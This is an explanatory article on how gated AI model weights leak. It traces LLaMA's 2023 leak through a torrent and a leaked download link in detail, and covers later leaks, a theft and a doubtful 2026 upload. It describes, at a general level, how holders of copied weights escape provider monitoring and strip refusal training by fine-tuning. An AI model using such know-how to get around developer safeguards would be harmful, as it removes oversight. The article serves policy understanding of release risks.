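# Leaks of restricted-access model weights: why gated releases fail to stay gated

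## What a gated release is and what counts as a leak

In a gated release, the developer of an AI model gives copies of the model's weights only to recipients it has approved, usually under a licence. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, stored as files. Gating falls between two more common practices: keeping the weights on the developer's own servers and letting customers send requests to the model, and publishing the weights for anyone to download. The best-known case is LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta offered to approved applicants on 24 February 2023. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), the weights leaked publicly a week later, on 3 March.

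### Why the file is enough

A language model produces text by arithmetic. Software turns the prompt into numbers, combines them with the model's weights through many layers, uses the result to pick the next word, and repeats the process with that word included. A trained model differs from an untrained one of the same design in its weights. The *Glossary* from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, defines weights as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output, including those of intermediate versions and later, adapted ones.

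The program that does the arithmetic need not be secret. Meta published its program for *LLaMA* openly, as a "minimal, hackable and readable example", while it kept the weights behind a form. Anyone who has both needs only hardware, which may be modest. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the smaller of these two freely downloadable models takes up 12.8 GiB and runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory, while the larger takes up 60.8 GiB and fits on a single 80 GB graphics processor (GPU). OpenAI reduced their size by quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, in this case about 4.25 for most of them. Larger models still need more hardware. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 750 GB of disk and two server nodes, according to Meta's *Getting the models*. But low hardware needs can be a selling point. Willison (2023), in *24th February 2023*, picked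 out a line from the LLaMA paper in which Meta's researchers recommended the 13-billion-parameter version because it would run on one GPU. This made the model easier to run for university laboratories, and also for anyone else who obtained the file.

Anyone who holds the weights can run the model on their own machine or a rented one, and the developer does not see this use by default, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). The holder can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples, and can make exact copies of it.

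A copy of the weights does not include the safeguards that a provider runs as separate software around a model. A company that serves a model from its own computers can screen prompts and answers, log what users do, look for signs of abuse and cut off the people responsible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes content filters and monitors of this kind as widely used and often effective, though attackers still get past them. When OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, it warned that some developers would have to add their own safeguards to match the protections built into OpenAI's products.

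Developers train many models to refuse harmful requests. This is one safeguard that remains when the model is copied, because the training changes the weights themselves. Anyone who holds the weights can undo it by fine-tuning, and OpenAI conceded that once a determined attacker did so, the company could not add new protections or revoke access. The first LLaMA had little of this protection, because Meta released it as a general-purpose base model, without tuning it for a particular use.

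### The forms of release

Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), published the month Meta announced LLaMA, ranks release options on six levels from fully closed to fully open. Solaiman treats gating as a choice separate from these levels, which a developer can make whether it hosts the model, offers it through an API (an interface through which other people's software sends requests to the provider's servers) or lets people download it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a table of seven levels, with no row for gated release between API access and weights anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) does list gated or researcher-only access as an intermediate point. Four forms of release are enough for discussing leaks.

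| Form of release | What outsiders hold | What the developer can see | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | Nothing, or a paper about the model | All use, since all of it is internal | Everything |
| API access | An account | Requests and answers, account by account | The account; it can also change the model or its filters for everyone |
| Gated weights | The files and a licence | Who applied and who got approval | The licence and further downloads, but not existing copies |
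| Open weights | The files, often with a licence | Little beyond download counts | Its own listing, but not existing copies |

The big change in this table is from API access to gated weights. A provider can stop a user from running a hosted model by closing their account, but someone whose licence to weights is withdrawn can still run the model without permission. A provider can also fix a flaw in a hosted model for every user at once, whereas a developer that has handed out weights can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch. Gating affects how many copies there are and who first receives them, but once a copy is out, the developer can do no more to it than to a copy of open weights.

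Solaiman made the same distinction. A developer can revoke access to a gated hosted model, but gating a download is "unreliable as a technical mechanism" because approved users can send the weights to others. Solaiman still saw some value in gating downloads because it makes sharing harder.

Some monitoring is still possible when a model runs outside the developer's own servers. Companies that host other people's models know which models their customers run, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could arrange some oversight with them. This oversight would not cover copies on private machines.

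People use these terms more loosely than the table does. Meta said it was "publicly releasing" LLaMA in the same announcement that told people to apply for it, and Guillaume Lample, one of the model's creators, called the weights "open and available" in a post reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *New Facebook/Meta LLMs* (2023). Scholars also define openness differently. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) uses "open-source" for downloads without a gate. Kapoor and colleagues count a model as open if its weights are widely available, even with some restrictions on users, because they consider such restrictions hard to enforce; their example is LLaMA. Readers who see "open model" in a text from 2023 should check whether users had to apply for access.

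### The parts of a gate

In February 2023, people applied for access to LLaMA through a Google form. Meta considered requests case by case and emailed successful applicants a signed link, which they pasted into a short script to download the files. Most gates since then have had the same four parts (an application, some vetting, a licence and a means of download), but they differ considerably in how much each part contributes to controlling access.

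The application collects identifying information. Meta's *Request Access to Llama Models*, the form for later models, collects a legal name, date of birth, email address, country, organisation and job title. Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models, requires people who request gated material to share a username and an email address, and the owner can ask for more. These fields don't show how the applicant will store the files.

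Vetting ranges from none to a person reading each request. On Hugging Face an owner can set approval to automatic, so the applicant clicks to agree and gets the files immediately. The stated purpose of the gate on the Swiss model family *Apertus 1.5* (2026) is to record that the user accepted the acceptable-use policy. Its weights carry a permissive open-source licence, so a copy shared outside the gate would hardly count as a leak. Other owners reject some applicants. Only these stricter gates select who gets the weights, so only their failure is significant. The forum post *Gated Models* describes medical models from a Stanford laboratory that asks applicants for details such as valid ethics training and rejects faulty forms. In *Request for Manual Review / Reset of Rejected SAM 3 Access*, landrock0720, an independent researcher, asked Meta to reconsider a rejected application for one of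 its image models.

The licence sets out what an approved recipient may do. Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT* made the permission personal, revocable and limited to non-commercial research. It banned military use, surveillance and biometric processing, among other things, and ended automatically if the recipient broke the terms. Its terms on sharing copies were less strict than one might expect. A recipient could not transfer or sublicense the rights, but the grant included the right to "reproduce, distribute, and create derivative works" for non-commercial research, and another clause required anyone who distributed a copy to enclose the licence. No clause required recipients to delete the files when the licence ended. The agreement referred to programs, algorithms, code and "software", but never to weights by name.

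The last step is the download. When a user opens a signed link, also called a presigned link, the server checks the link and not the person using it, so anyone who has the link can fetch the files while it works. Meta now limits this by making each link expire after 24 hours or five downloads, though users can ask for a new one. Hugging Face ties access to an account instead. According to its *Hub documentation*, an owner can reject a previously accepted user at any time and can download a report on who has had access. Rejection closes the repository to that user but doesn't remove files already on the user's disk.

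### Why developers choose a gate

Most researchers lacked the resources to train and run large language models, and Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) argued that this was holding back work on known faults such as bias, toxic output and misinformation. Meta believed that giving researchers the weights of smaller models would help. But "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse", it would grant access only to academic researchers, to people affiliated with government, civil society and academic organisations, and to industrial research laboratories.

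An API would have done more to prevent misuse but would have been less useful for research. Kapoor and colleagues note that research on how a model works inside, and some research on its security, needs the weights. Companies that serve models over an API also tend to retire them, after which nobody can repeat the experiments. Meta's announcement did not define misuse. The best guide to what it meant is the licence, which lists commercial or production use as its first prohibition. That looks like a business concern at least as much as a safety one.

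Other developers have used a gate as a trial period. AI Sweden, a national research centre, gave the weights of its Nordic language model to research users in the region after checking their applications by hand. Ekgren, Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues (2023) report in *GPT-SW3* that the restricted phase lasted about six months and was used to collect evidence of flaws before deciding on a wider release. AI Sweden found no serious flaws and then released the weights openly. A leak would have embarrassed a developer in that position and brought forward a release it was already considering.

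Bloomberg also considered a gated release and decided against it. *BloombergGPT* (2023) reports that the company kept the weights of its finance language model private, partly because outsiders can extract training text from a model's weights, so sharing them might have exposed the company's financial data. The paper adds that "giving selective access to researchers isn't a guarantee" against a leak. Any developer considering a gate should ask what would happen if the files became public, since a licence and an application form are weak protection against an intolerable outcome.

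### Leak, theft, access leak and distillation

News reports use "leak" for several different events. In the strict sense, a leak happens when weights spread beyond the approved recipients through someone who had legitimate access. For example, an approved researcher leaks the weights by putting them on a file-sharing network. A developer can reduce this risk by approving fewer recipients and choosing them more carefully, but it cannot recall the files once they are public.

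Theft is when someone takes weights that nobody gave them. An intruder might break into a company's computers and copy an unreleased model, or an employee with no right to the files might take them. No gate is involved, and the remedy is ordinary, though demanding, computer security.

In an access leak, unapproved people use a model on the provider's servers without obtaining its weights. A small access leak occurs when an approved user lends a friend their password. Anthropic had a more serious one in 2026 with its restricted model Mythos. The provider can end an access leak by shutting off the accounts or credentials involved, but a developer whose weights have leaked cannot stop their use this way.

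Distillation copies a model's abilities without copying its weights. A firm might send the model many questions through an API account and train its own model on the answers. The result is a new set of weights that performs somewhat like the original. The provider can defend against this by limiting use and monitoring for unusual patterns of requests, but only while the firm is still querying the model.

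Some cases are borderline. A burglar who copies weights from an approved university's server has committed theft, not a leak, even though the university got its copy through the gated release. An applicant approved under a false name is still a recipient, because the developer handed over the files, so publishing them is a leak. Breaking the licence is not in itself a leak. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models served Chinese military purposes despite a ban in the licence terms. If they are true, this use broke the licence but involved no leak, since anyone could download those models. A researcher who passes a gated copy to just one colleague has leaked it, though probably nobody else will ever know.

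When model weights appear from an anonymous source, outsiders often cannot tell whether they were leaked or stolen, because the weights are the same in both cases. The developer may be able to tell if it gave each recipient a copy with a unique hidden mark, known as a fingerprint.

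## How LLaMA became public within about a week

LLaMA's weights were fairly clearly leaked rather than stolen. Whoever published them also published, apparently by accident, the private download link that Meta had sent to an approved applicant. As a result, outsiders can trace the release in some detail, from the application form of 24 February 2023 to a full copy on another company's servers in the early hours of 5 March.

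### From the application form to the torrent

Meta announced LLaMA in four sizes, with roughly 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, and put the link to the application form in the research paper. On 27 February a user of Meta's repository on GitHub, the code-sharing site, asked whether anyone had applied successfully, and on 1 March another asked the same question. The first complaints from people who had a download link or files came in the early hours of 2 March, UTC. One applicant had Meta's approval but could not get the download to work.

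Later that day, a user called "llamanon" posted a torrent link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The post appeared in a long-running thread where people tried out chatbots for role-play. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* puts it at about 9:45 pm Indian time (16:15 UTC) on Thursday 2 March. People downloading a torrent pass pieces of the files to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Accounts differ on what the torrent contained. Analytics India Magazine mentions only the smallest and largest models, while *Runaway LLaMA* says the link led to the entire package.

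They also differ on the date. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* and *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* both give 3 March, but the earlier date fits the other evidence better. The torrent must have existed by 23:05 UTC on 2 March, when somebody opened a pull request (a proposed change to a project's files) to add it to Meta's own repository. It was already 3 March in India and much of Europe by then, and the news spread that day, which may be the only reasons for the later date.

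The pull request was partly a joke. Its title was about saving bandwidth by using a torrent "to distribute more efficiently", and it included a link to Meta's application form. Anyone with a GitHub account can open a pull request on a public project, so visitors could see this one whether or not Meta accepted it. By the end of 3 March, a commenter on GitHub was arguing that Meta might as well release the weights to everyone, since the form now delayed only the people willing to fill it in.

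If Meta sent its first download links around 1 or 2 March, as the messages on the repository suggest, the weights leaked perhaps a day after anyone outside the company had them. Most accounts say the leak took a week because they count from the announcement. Some recipients may have had the files earlier and said nothing, so the true interval could be longer than a day.

As far as anyone can tell, Meta's application and vetting process worked as designed, approving some people and keeping others waiting. But Meta vetted applicants only before giving them access, and after that it had only the licence to restrain what they did with the files. The licence was weak because its wording on sharing copies was loose and an anonymous poster was unlikely to be held to account for breaking it.

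### What the emailed link could do

Meta delivered the files through a presigned link. This is a web address that contains a short statement of what the holder may fetch and until when, and a signature that the files' owner made from that statement with a secret key. The server sends the file only if the signature matches the statement and the link has not expired. Changing even one character of the statement invalidates the signature, so a recipient can't extend a link or forge a new one.

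The link works no matter who uses it, which is convenient for both sides. The recipient needs no account or password, and a short script can do all the downloading. Meta's script for LLaMA is about thirty lines long. The user pasted in the link from the email, listed the sizes they wanted and ran the script. The same link worked for all four sizes because it had an asterisk in place of a file name. The script replaced the asterisk with the name of each file in turn, starting with the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into pieces for the model) and continuing through the weights, which came in eight parts for the largest model.

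The script ended each download with a checksum test. A checksum is a short value computed from a file's contents, and comparing it with the expected value shows whether the file arrived intact. The test doesn't help the developer restrict access, because an exact copy passes on anyone's machine.

Meta could have limited the damage from a leaked link by making it expire quickly or capping the number of downloads, as it does now. The leaker's link still worked more than two days after the torrent appeared.

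### The leaker's link and the first mirror

Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who goes by shawwn on GitHub, made that link famous. He had earlier compiled Books3, a collection of books that Meta used to train LLaMA. On 6 March he gave The Verge a long written interview, which he later published in full.

He had heard about LLaMA and wanted to try it, so he started the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours. While he waited, he looked through the files that had already arrived and found a working download link that Meta had sent to the person who leaked the model. He used it to download the weights directly from Meta at 220 MB/s. Within about half an hour he was experimenting with the model, and he decided to tell everyone.

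Presser's notes from that night, *llama-dl*, give a peak speed of 220 MB/s but an average of about 120 MB/s. They also record a timed run that downloaded all 219 GiB in 19 minutes and 21 seconds, or about 200 MB/s. The torrent ran at about 11 MB/s, so Meta itself was briefly the fastest unauthorised source of LLaMA.

Meta closed the link within about two hours of Presser's announcement, which cut off access through it for everyone at once. This was the only time in this episode that the company used a technical control over distribution. Presser at first thought the matter was over, then realized that he still had the files and could distribute them himself. He needed an affordable way to do it, since hosting companies usually charge for every gigabyte that other people download, and a popular file of this size could run up a bill of thousands of dollars. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure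 company, had a storage service without that charge, so he copied everything there and changed his script to fetch from the new address.

This was a mirror, another copy hosted by someone else. Presser recalled in the interview that the job took 90 minutes, but the time stamps in his notes are 75 minutes apart. The mirror was slower than Meta's server but, according to the later version of his notes, still delivered the full set in under two hours. His announcement drew more than 140,000 views. He assumed that thousands of people downloaded the weights as a result, but gave no count.

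Put on one clock, the events show how little the gate controlled at each stage.

| Time (UTC) | Event | What Meta could still control |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Meta announces LLaMA and opens the form | Who receives the files |
| About 1–2 March | Approved applicants begin to report on their downloads | Who else receives a link, but not what recipients do with the files |
| 2 March, 16:15 | "llamanon" posts the torrent | Its own server, including the link inside the torrent |
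| 2 March, 23:05 | Someone proposes adding the torrent to Meta's repository | The contents of its own page |
| 5 March, around 07:00 | Presser publicises the leaker's link | The link, which now serves strangers |
| 5 March, 08:43 | Meta closes the link | Further downloads from Meta |
| 5 March, 09:58 | Presser finishes the mirror | Nothing that someone seeking a copy would need |

About 64 hours passed between the 4chan post and the closing of the link. Closing it on 2 March would probably have made little difference, perhaps delaying the spread of the weights by a day or so. Without the link, Presser would have had to wait for the torrent, which was unreliable at first. On the evening of 3 March, one user complained that nobody was sharing a complete copy. But the torrent was working again by the next day, and anyone who finished the download could have built the same mirror.

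Presser wrote that knowingly using a private link intended for someone else might technically be illegal, but that Meta would risk its reputation among researchers if it went after people for using something it advertised as open source. Meta had described the gated release as a public one, which made his argument easier to make.

### Whether the copy was genuine

The torrent was posted anonymously on 4chan and could have contained a different model or malicious code, but two separate checks indicate that the weights were real. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared the leaked version with the official one and told The Verge that they matched. Other researchers who had downloaded the leaked copy also considered it legitimate, but they had no official copy to compare it with and could judge only by how the model behaved.

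Presser's check was in some ways the stronger one, although he ran it for a different purpose, to reassure people that his script was safe. A torrent includes a list of hashes, which are values computed from each piece of the files, and torrent software checks its pieces against that list before sharing them. Presser downloaded the weights from Meta's server through the leaker's link, then pointed a torrent program at the folder. The program began sharing immediately, which meant that Meta's files were identical to those in the torrent and nobody had altered the weights.

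These matches also bear on Analytics India Magazine's claim that the leaker had left in a unique identifier that Meta put in the model to catch leakers. Presser's account suggests that the link in the accompanying script identified the leaker instead. If Meta had hidden a different mark in each recipient's weights, Di Ferrante's official copy should have differed from the leaked one, at least if he compared the files exactly, which The Verge does not specify. Most likely, every recipient got the same file. Presser thought Meta could still find the leaker by looking up the link in its records.

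### Why so many people wanted it

Demand for LLaMA rested first on its test results. In the *LLaMA* paper, Meta's researchers reported that the 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3, an OpenAI model more than ten times its size, on most benchmarks. On common-sense reasoning, it won five of the seven tests for which the paper gives a GPT-3 score. It scored 78.1 to GPT-3's 60.5 on yes-or-no questions, but only 79.2 to 78.9 on choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage. The 65-billion-parameter model was competitive with the best models from Google and DeepMind, which the public could not download.

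The small models did well because Meta trained them for an unusually long time. Earlier research on getting the best model from a fixed amount of training compute recommended about 200 billion tokens, or pieces of words, for a model with 10 billion parameters. Meta's researchers cared more about the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Training a small model for longer takes more compute than that rule would suggest, but the model then needs less each time somebody uses it. They trained the two smaller versions on a trillion tokens each, and noted that the smallest was still improving at that point. Training small models this way also made a leaked copy far more useful to a hobbyist than GPT-3's weights would have been.

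People could already use GPT-3 and ChatGPT, but only through interfaces that left OpenAI in control, as The Decoder noted. Many people interested in LLaMA did not qualify under Meta's eligibility rules. On the day of the announcement, a hobbyist asked on Meta's repository for open weights to use for interactive fiction. The next day, another user objected that the rules excluded independent researchers and people in countries without large institutions. Many people in the 4chan thread where the torrent appeared had no research project to list on an application.

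People who had the files still faced obstacles to using them well. The Verge described LLaMA as a "raw" system, without the further training that makes a chatbot answer questions. Stella Biderman, director of the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, told the same outlet that computing power would be the main constraint, because most people did not own hardware that could run the largest version. She was right that most people did not own such hardware, but they could rent it. By 5 March a user had reported running the largest model on a single rented GPU for $1.50 an hour, with each weight stored in 8 bits.

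The smaller versions soon ran on home computers. According to Analytics India Magazine, the smallest model at first needed close to 30 GB of graphics memory, more than any ordinary gaming card had. Within days, users had shrunk it enough to run on one Nvidia RTX 3060, a mid-range card, and one person ran it on a desktop processor without a graphics card, at several words a second. On 11 March, Willison (2023) wrote in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* that LLaMA would probably matter more as proof that language models could run on consumer hardware than as a foundation for later products. The next day, a developer had it running on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer about the size of a bank card.

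For a few days, the leaked model looked poor. Early users posted rambling, repetitive answers, and one version could not identify Captain Picard. On the night of the mirror, Presser wrote that LLaMA was probably not up to OpenAI's standard. He then examined Meta's sample program and blamed its settings. He thought they made word choice too random and caused repetition by not penalizing it. After changing them, he found the output close to GPT-3's. This was one enthusiast's impression after a couple of hours of Star Trek prompts, but he published the improved settings without Meta's involvement, and Meta could not stop anyone who had the weights from trying them.

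### Meta's reply and what remains unknown

Meta said little in public. It gave its fullest statement to Vice, whose article *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. A spokesperson wrote that Meta had shared LLaMA for research, as it had earlier models, and that although "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", the company believed its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. Vice observed that Meta did not deny the leak. The Verge attributed the line about circumvention to Joelle Pineau, then managing director of Meta AI, but could not get the company to discuss whether the files were authentic or where they had come from. Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023) reported that Meta also said it would not give up its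 open research practices. Meanwhile, Meta had begun asking websites to remove copies, which strongly suggests that the files were its own.

If Presser is right about the link, the leak began with an application that Meta had approved, and the weights left through the channel Meta had set up to distribute them. "Circumvent" fits the people who downloaded the torrent without applying, but it is an odd word for the leak itself. Stricter vetting might or might not have stopped that applicant. Meta never explained publicly what it looked for in an application, so outsiders can't tell whether this one should have raised suspicion.

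The leaker's identity is still not public. Presser doubted that the leaker was a Meta employee, because the company was sending links to outside researchers and one of those links was in the torrent. The link is good evidence of where the files came from but weaker evidence of who posted them, since it would also have worked for a colleague who had been forwarded the email or for an intruder in the recipient's mailbox. If it was an intruder, the leak would count as a theft. Meta presumably kept a list of the links it sent, so it may know more, but it has not said whether it identified anyone.

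Meta also did not say how many people it had approved by 2 March. Presser referred to "select, hand-picked" engineers and groups, and Analytics India Magazine referred to a select few researchers, but neither gave a number. The leaker could therefore have been one recipient in twenty or one in several thousand, and those rates would support quite different conclusions about how far a developer can trust the people it approves.

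## How often gated weights leak: other cases and gates that held

Other gated models leaked both before and after LLaMA. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked in August 2022, and a successor leaked in July 2023. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model appeared online in July 2024, a day before its release. In these three cases the developer was about to publish the weights, whereas Meta had announced no such plan for LLaMA. Several other gates seem to have held, including one that Meta ran less than a year before LLaMA under nearly the same rules.

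### Two image models that leaked ahead of release

Stable Diffusion generates images from written descriptions. Stability AI and its partners released it in two stages, starting with researchers on 10 August 2022. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* said that researchers could download the weights from Hugging Face once they had access, and that a public release would follow soon. *Incident 314* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, describes the model as reportedly leaked on 4chan before its release date and dates the incident to 17 August. Stability AI published the weights for everyone on 22 August. If the leak happened on 17 August, the gate lasted a week and failed five days before the public release. The database's date may instead refer to the celebrity deepfakes that give the entry its title, in which case the leak came earlier.

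Demand was already high. Stability AI reported that more than 10,000 beta testers were making 1.7 million images a day. These testers used the model on the company's servers, so they had no weights to leak, but many of them presumably wanted their own copy. The model ran on a consumer graphics card, where it needed less than 10 GB of memory and produced a picture in a few seconds. The file was about 4 GB, roughly a fiftieth of the size of the full LLaMA set, and a person could pass it on in an afternoon over a home connection.

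Stability AI took the same approach the following summer. On 22 June 2023 it announced SDXL 0.9, a larger successor, and invited researchers to apply on Hugging Face for its two parts, a base model and a "refiner" that improves the base model's pictures. Approval for either part covered both, and the licence allowed only research. Everyone else could try the model through the company's hosted service. By early July, about two weeks later, both parts were circulating on file-sharing networks. Stability AI had planned an open release of the finished version, SDXL 1.0, for mid-July and published it on 26 July.

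Hobbyists had spent the year since Stable Diffusion's release building tools and fine-tuned variants, but they couldn't use them with a model on someone else's server. The hosted service showed them what SDXL could do, which probably made the weights more attractive. The coming release also lowered the stakes for whoever leaked the files, since everyone would have a better version within weeks.

### Llama 3.1 405B, a day early

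The finished Llama 3.1 405B model leaked before its launch, when Meta had not yet invited anyone to apply for access. Meta's own staff had copies, and presumably so did some of the more than 25 partners that were ready to offer the Llama 3.1 models on launch day. Limiting access to launch partners is also a form of gating, though it involves no public application form.

GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*, a newsletter sent on the day Llama 3.1 405B was released, reported that the model had allegedly leaked the day before through a Hugging Face repository, and that 4chan users were offering it for download. NewBeeNLP, in *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta's Newest LLM*, suggested that the repository's owner had not made it private in time. If so, the leak began with a wrong repository setting and did not require anyone with access to leak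 the weights deliberately. It is unclear who owned the repository.

The evidence is much thinner than for LLaMA, because both accounts mostly repeat what users were posting. They roughly agree on the download size, which GenAI360 gives as almost 820 GB and NewBeeNLP as about 764 GB. These are the same amount if the smaller figure is in binary gigabytes, and close to the disk space that Meta's instructions call for.

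The weights of Llama 3.1 405B leaked about a day before Meta released them. The Decoder's *Meta launches largest Llama model complete with weights* had relayed a report that the release would come on 23 July, after rumours that Meta might keep the weights to itself. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* confirms the date and ranks the model second of the 67 it was tracking at the time. Large files slow a leak but evidently don't prevent one. This model was good enough to attract people willing to share 820 GB of files, although hardly any of them could have run it at home.

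### NovelAI and the record on theft

NovelAI, a subscription service for AI-written fiction and anime-style pictures, never offered its weights to anyone. On 3 October 2022 it launched an image generator built by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion. Three days later an intruder broke into the company's GitHub account and other code repositories. NovelAI acknowledged the breach the next day and said the intruder had taken proprietary software and source code. A torrent that spread through 4chan also contained the image models. LLaMA's weights ended up on 4chan too, but NovelAI's were stolen rather than passed on by an approved recipient. Better vetting or a stricter licence would not have helped, because the security of the company's own accounts failed.

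Taken literally, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* seems to contradict this case, since it found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. NovelAI confirmed the break-in, and its models were circulating publicly within days. The finding makes more sense if it applies only to the kind of model the passage discusses, closed general-purpose systems that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. NovelAI's generator was a small company's adaptation of a model that anyone could download. The company arguably confirmed only the theft of software, not explicitly of weights, but that seems a weak reason to leave the case out.

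Even in its narrower sense, the finding is weak evidence that the leading developers' weights are safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* itself cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, and notes that some developers have made no public commitments on security. A government that stole a frontier model would have good reason to use it secretly. The public knows about the NovelAI theft because the intruder leaked the weights.

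Later reports of theft do not always involve weights. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes Anthropic's complaint that firms had used large networks of accounts to extract the capabilities of its model Claude. That is distillation, and the weights stayed on Anthropic's servers. The same entry covers a separate packaging error that led Anthropic to publish about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. Source code is not weights either, but a much more dramatic claim eight months later took its name from this leak.

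### The alleged Numbat upload

In November 2026 an anonymous user posted what purported to be an unfinished Anthropic model on Hugging Face. In *numbat*, burner22 described it as a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through training) of Anthropic's next Mythos-class model. It supposedly had about 14 trillion parameters, stored in 772 files totalling 7.72 TB. Anthropic had not given these weights to anyone, so a genuine upload would mean that an insider or an intruder had taken them. It would also be the first publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model.

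The description listed reasons to believe it. The first was that "numbat" appears as the codename of an unreleased model in the source code that leaked in March. But that code had been public for months, so anyone could have borrowed the name. burner22 also argued that the design matched what people would expect of Anthropic's next model, but an invented design could match those expectations too. The remaining reasons were technical: the files were consistent with one another, and the numbers in them were valid in the compressed format. Properly encoded random numbers would pass the same tests.

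Hugging Face's page showed 6.8 trillion parameters, half the number claimed, but the discrepancy probably comes from how the parameters were counted. The NVFP4 format uses four bits per weight plus one shared byte for every 16 weights, or 0.5625 bytes per weight. At that rate, 7.72 TB holds about 13.7 trillion weights. Software commonly packs two four-bit weights into each byte, and a counter that treats each of those bytes as one parameter would arrive at about 6.9 trillion. The figures are therefore consistent, but this doesn't prove the weights are authentic, because a forger could have calculated matching figures.

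The size of an upload doesn't prove much either. Another Hugging Face page, *vacuum-16t*, offers a "model" with 16.5 trillion parameters, all of them zero. According to its maker, who wanted to top the site's ranking by size, Hugging Face calculates the parameter count from each file's header, which lists the dimensions of the tables of numbers inside, and never reads the numbers themselves. It also splits uploads into blocks and transfers identical blocks only once, so the maker sent about 692 KB to create a repository with a nominal size of 8.25 TB. Anyone who opened a file would notice the zeros, but a more careful forger could presumably fill a few blocks with plausible noise and repeat those.

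Running the model would be a better test, because a nearly finished language model would produce fluent text and noise would produce gibberish. But burner22 estimated that just holding the weights would take about 85 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, so most curious downloaders couldn't run it. Even fluent output would show only that the files contained a working model, not who trained it. An engineer confirmed the origin of the leaked LLaMA files by comparing them with an official copy. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that the chief executive of the French developer Mistral confirmed the origin of miqu, a model that leaked in early 2024.

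Nothing comparable supports Numbat. The nearest thing to a response from Anthropic came on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model, partly to improve the security of its weights. Wright (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*, quotes Amodei as saying that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents" or to credible concern about one. That denial concerns only the reason for the delay, so it leaves open whether any particular upload is genuine. But it would be a strange thing to write if the company knew that 7.72 TB of its next model was on a public website. The upload is probably a fabrication, although that is unproven. Its page showed 5,846 downloads in a month.

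### Gates with no known leak

The gated releases of OPT-175B, GPT-SW3 and AlphaFold 3 have had no well-known leaks. That absence is most of the evidence that their gates held. No developer can certify that all its recipients kept their copies to themselves, and a copy passed privately between two laboratories would leave no public trace.

OPT-175B is the most instructive comparison with LLaMA because Meta controlled access to both. Meta announced OPT-175B, a language model the same size as GPT-3, in May 2022. Anyone could download the smaller versions, but the largest required an application. The list of eligible groups was almost word for word the one Meta used for LLaMA ten months later. Since the developer was the same and the eligibility rules were nearly so, the application form probably explains little of the difference in outcome.

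Hardware may help explain why the gate on OPT-175B held. The model took up about 350 GB at the usual precision, and Meta described running it on 16 data-centre GPUs, while the smallest LLaMA soon ran on a gaming graphics card. The availability of substitutes may also have helped. Anyone who wanted to experiment could use the smaller OPT models straight away, and within about ten weeks an international collaboration had released BLOOM, a model of almost the same size, for anyone to download. Timing must have mattered too. OPT-175B came out six months before ChatGPT, when far fewer people wanted a language model at home. By July 2023 Meta had counted more than 100,000 requests for the first LLaMA. Some researchers hardly noticed OPT-175B's gate. Ekgren and colleagues, for example, mark the model as open in a table of large models, meaning that its weights are accessible for download.

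Their own model, GPT-SW3, had a more restricted release, a six-month trial open only to the Nordic language-technology community under a licence that also restricted use. Ekgren and colleagues report that the trial revealed no "adversarial effects", but they do not define the phrase or mention leaks, so this does not confirm that nobody passed on a copy. It does suggest that AI Sweden had noticed nothing bad enough to make it reconsider an open release.

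Few people outside the Nordic countries had reason to want GPT-SW3. Ekgren and colleagues compared models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. Their 40-billion-parameter version did better than Falcon 40B, an openly available model of the same size, on Swedish (1.92 against 2.02) but worse on English (1.97 against 1.82). GPT-3, which anyone could rent from OpenAI, beat both GPT-SW3 and another open model in eight of 13 English-language tests. English-speaking hobbyists had better options, and the Nordic researchers who would benefit most from GPT-SW3 could apply for access.

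AlphaFold 3 is the hardest of the three cases to dismiss. Google DeepMind's model predicts the structures of proteins and of the other molecules that bind to them, which makes it valuable for designing drugs. In November 2024 the company published the code and began giving the weights to academic researchers on request, for non-commercial use. The weights take up only about 1 GB and run on a single GPU, so they would have been easier to leak than LLaMA's. Yet no public leak on a scale close to LLaMA's has come to light.

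The terms may have helped, since they forbid recipients to share the weights outside their organisation, whereas LLaMA's licence was vague. A structural biologist who applies under their own name would also risk their career by leaking them. The gate also shut out a different group of people, mainly the pharmaceutical industry. Academics qualified for access, and anyone with a non-commercial question could use a free web service that DeepMind had opened earlier that year. A drug company would take a serious legal risk by building a research programme on leaked files, and by the end of 2024 it could instead use Chai-1 or Boltz-1, two similar models whose weights were licensed for commercial use.

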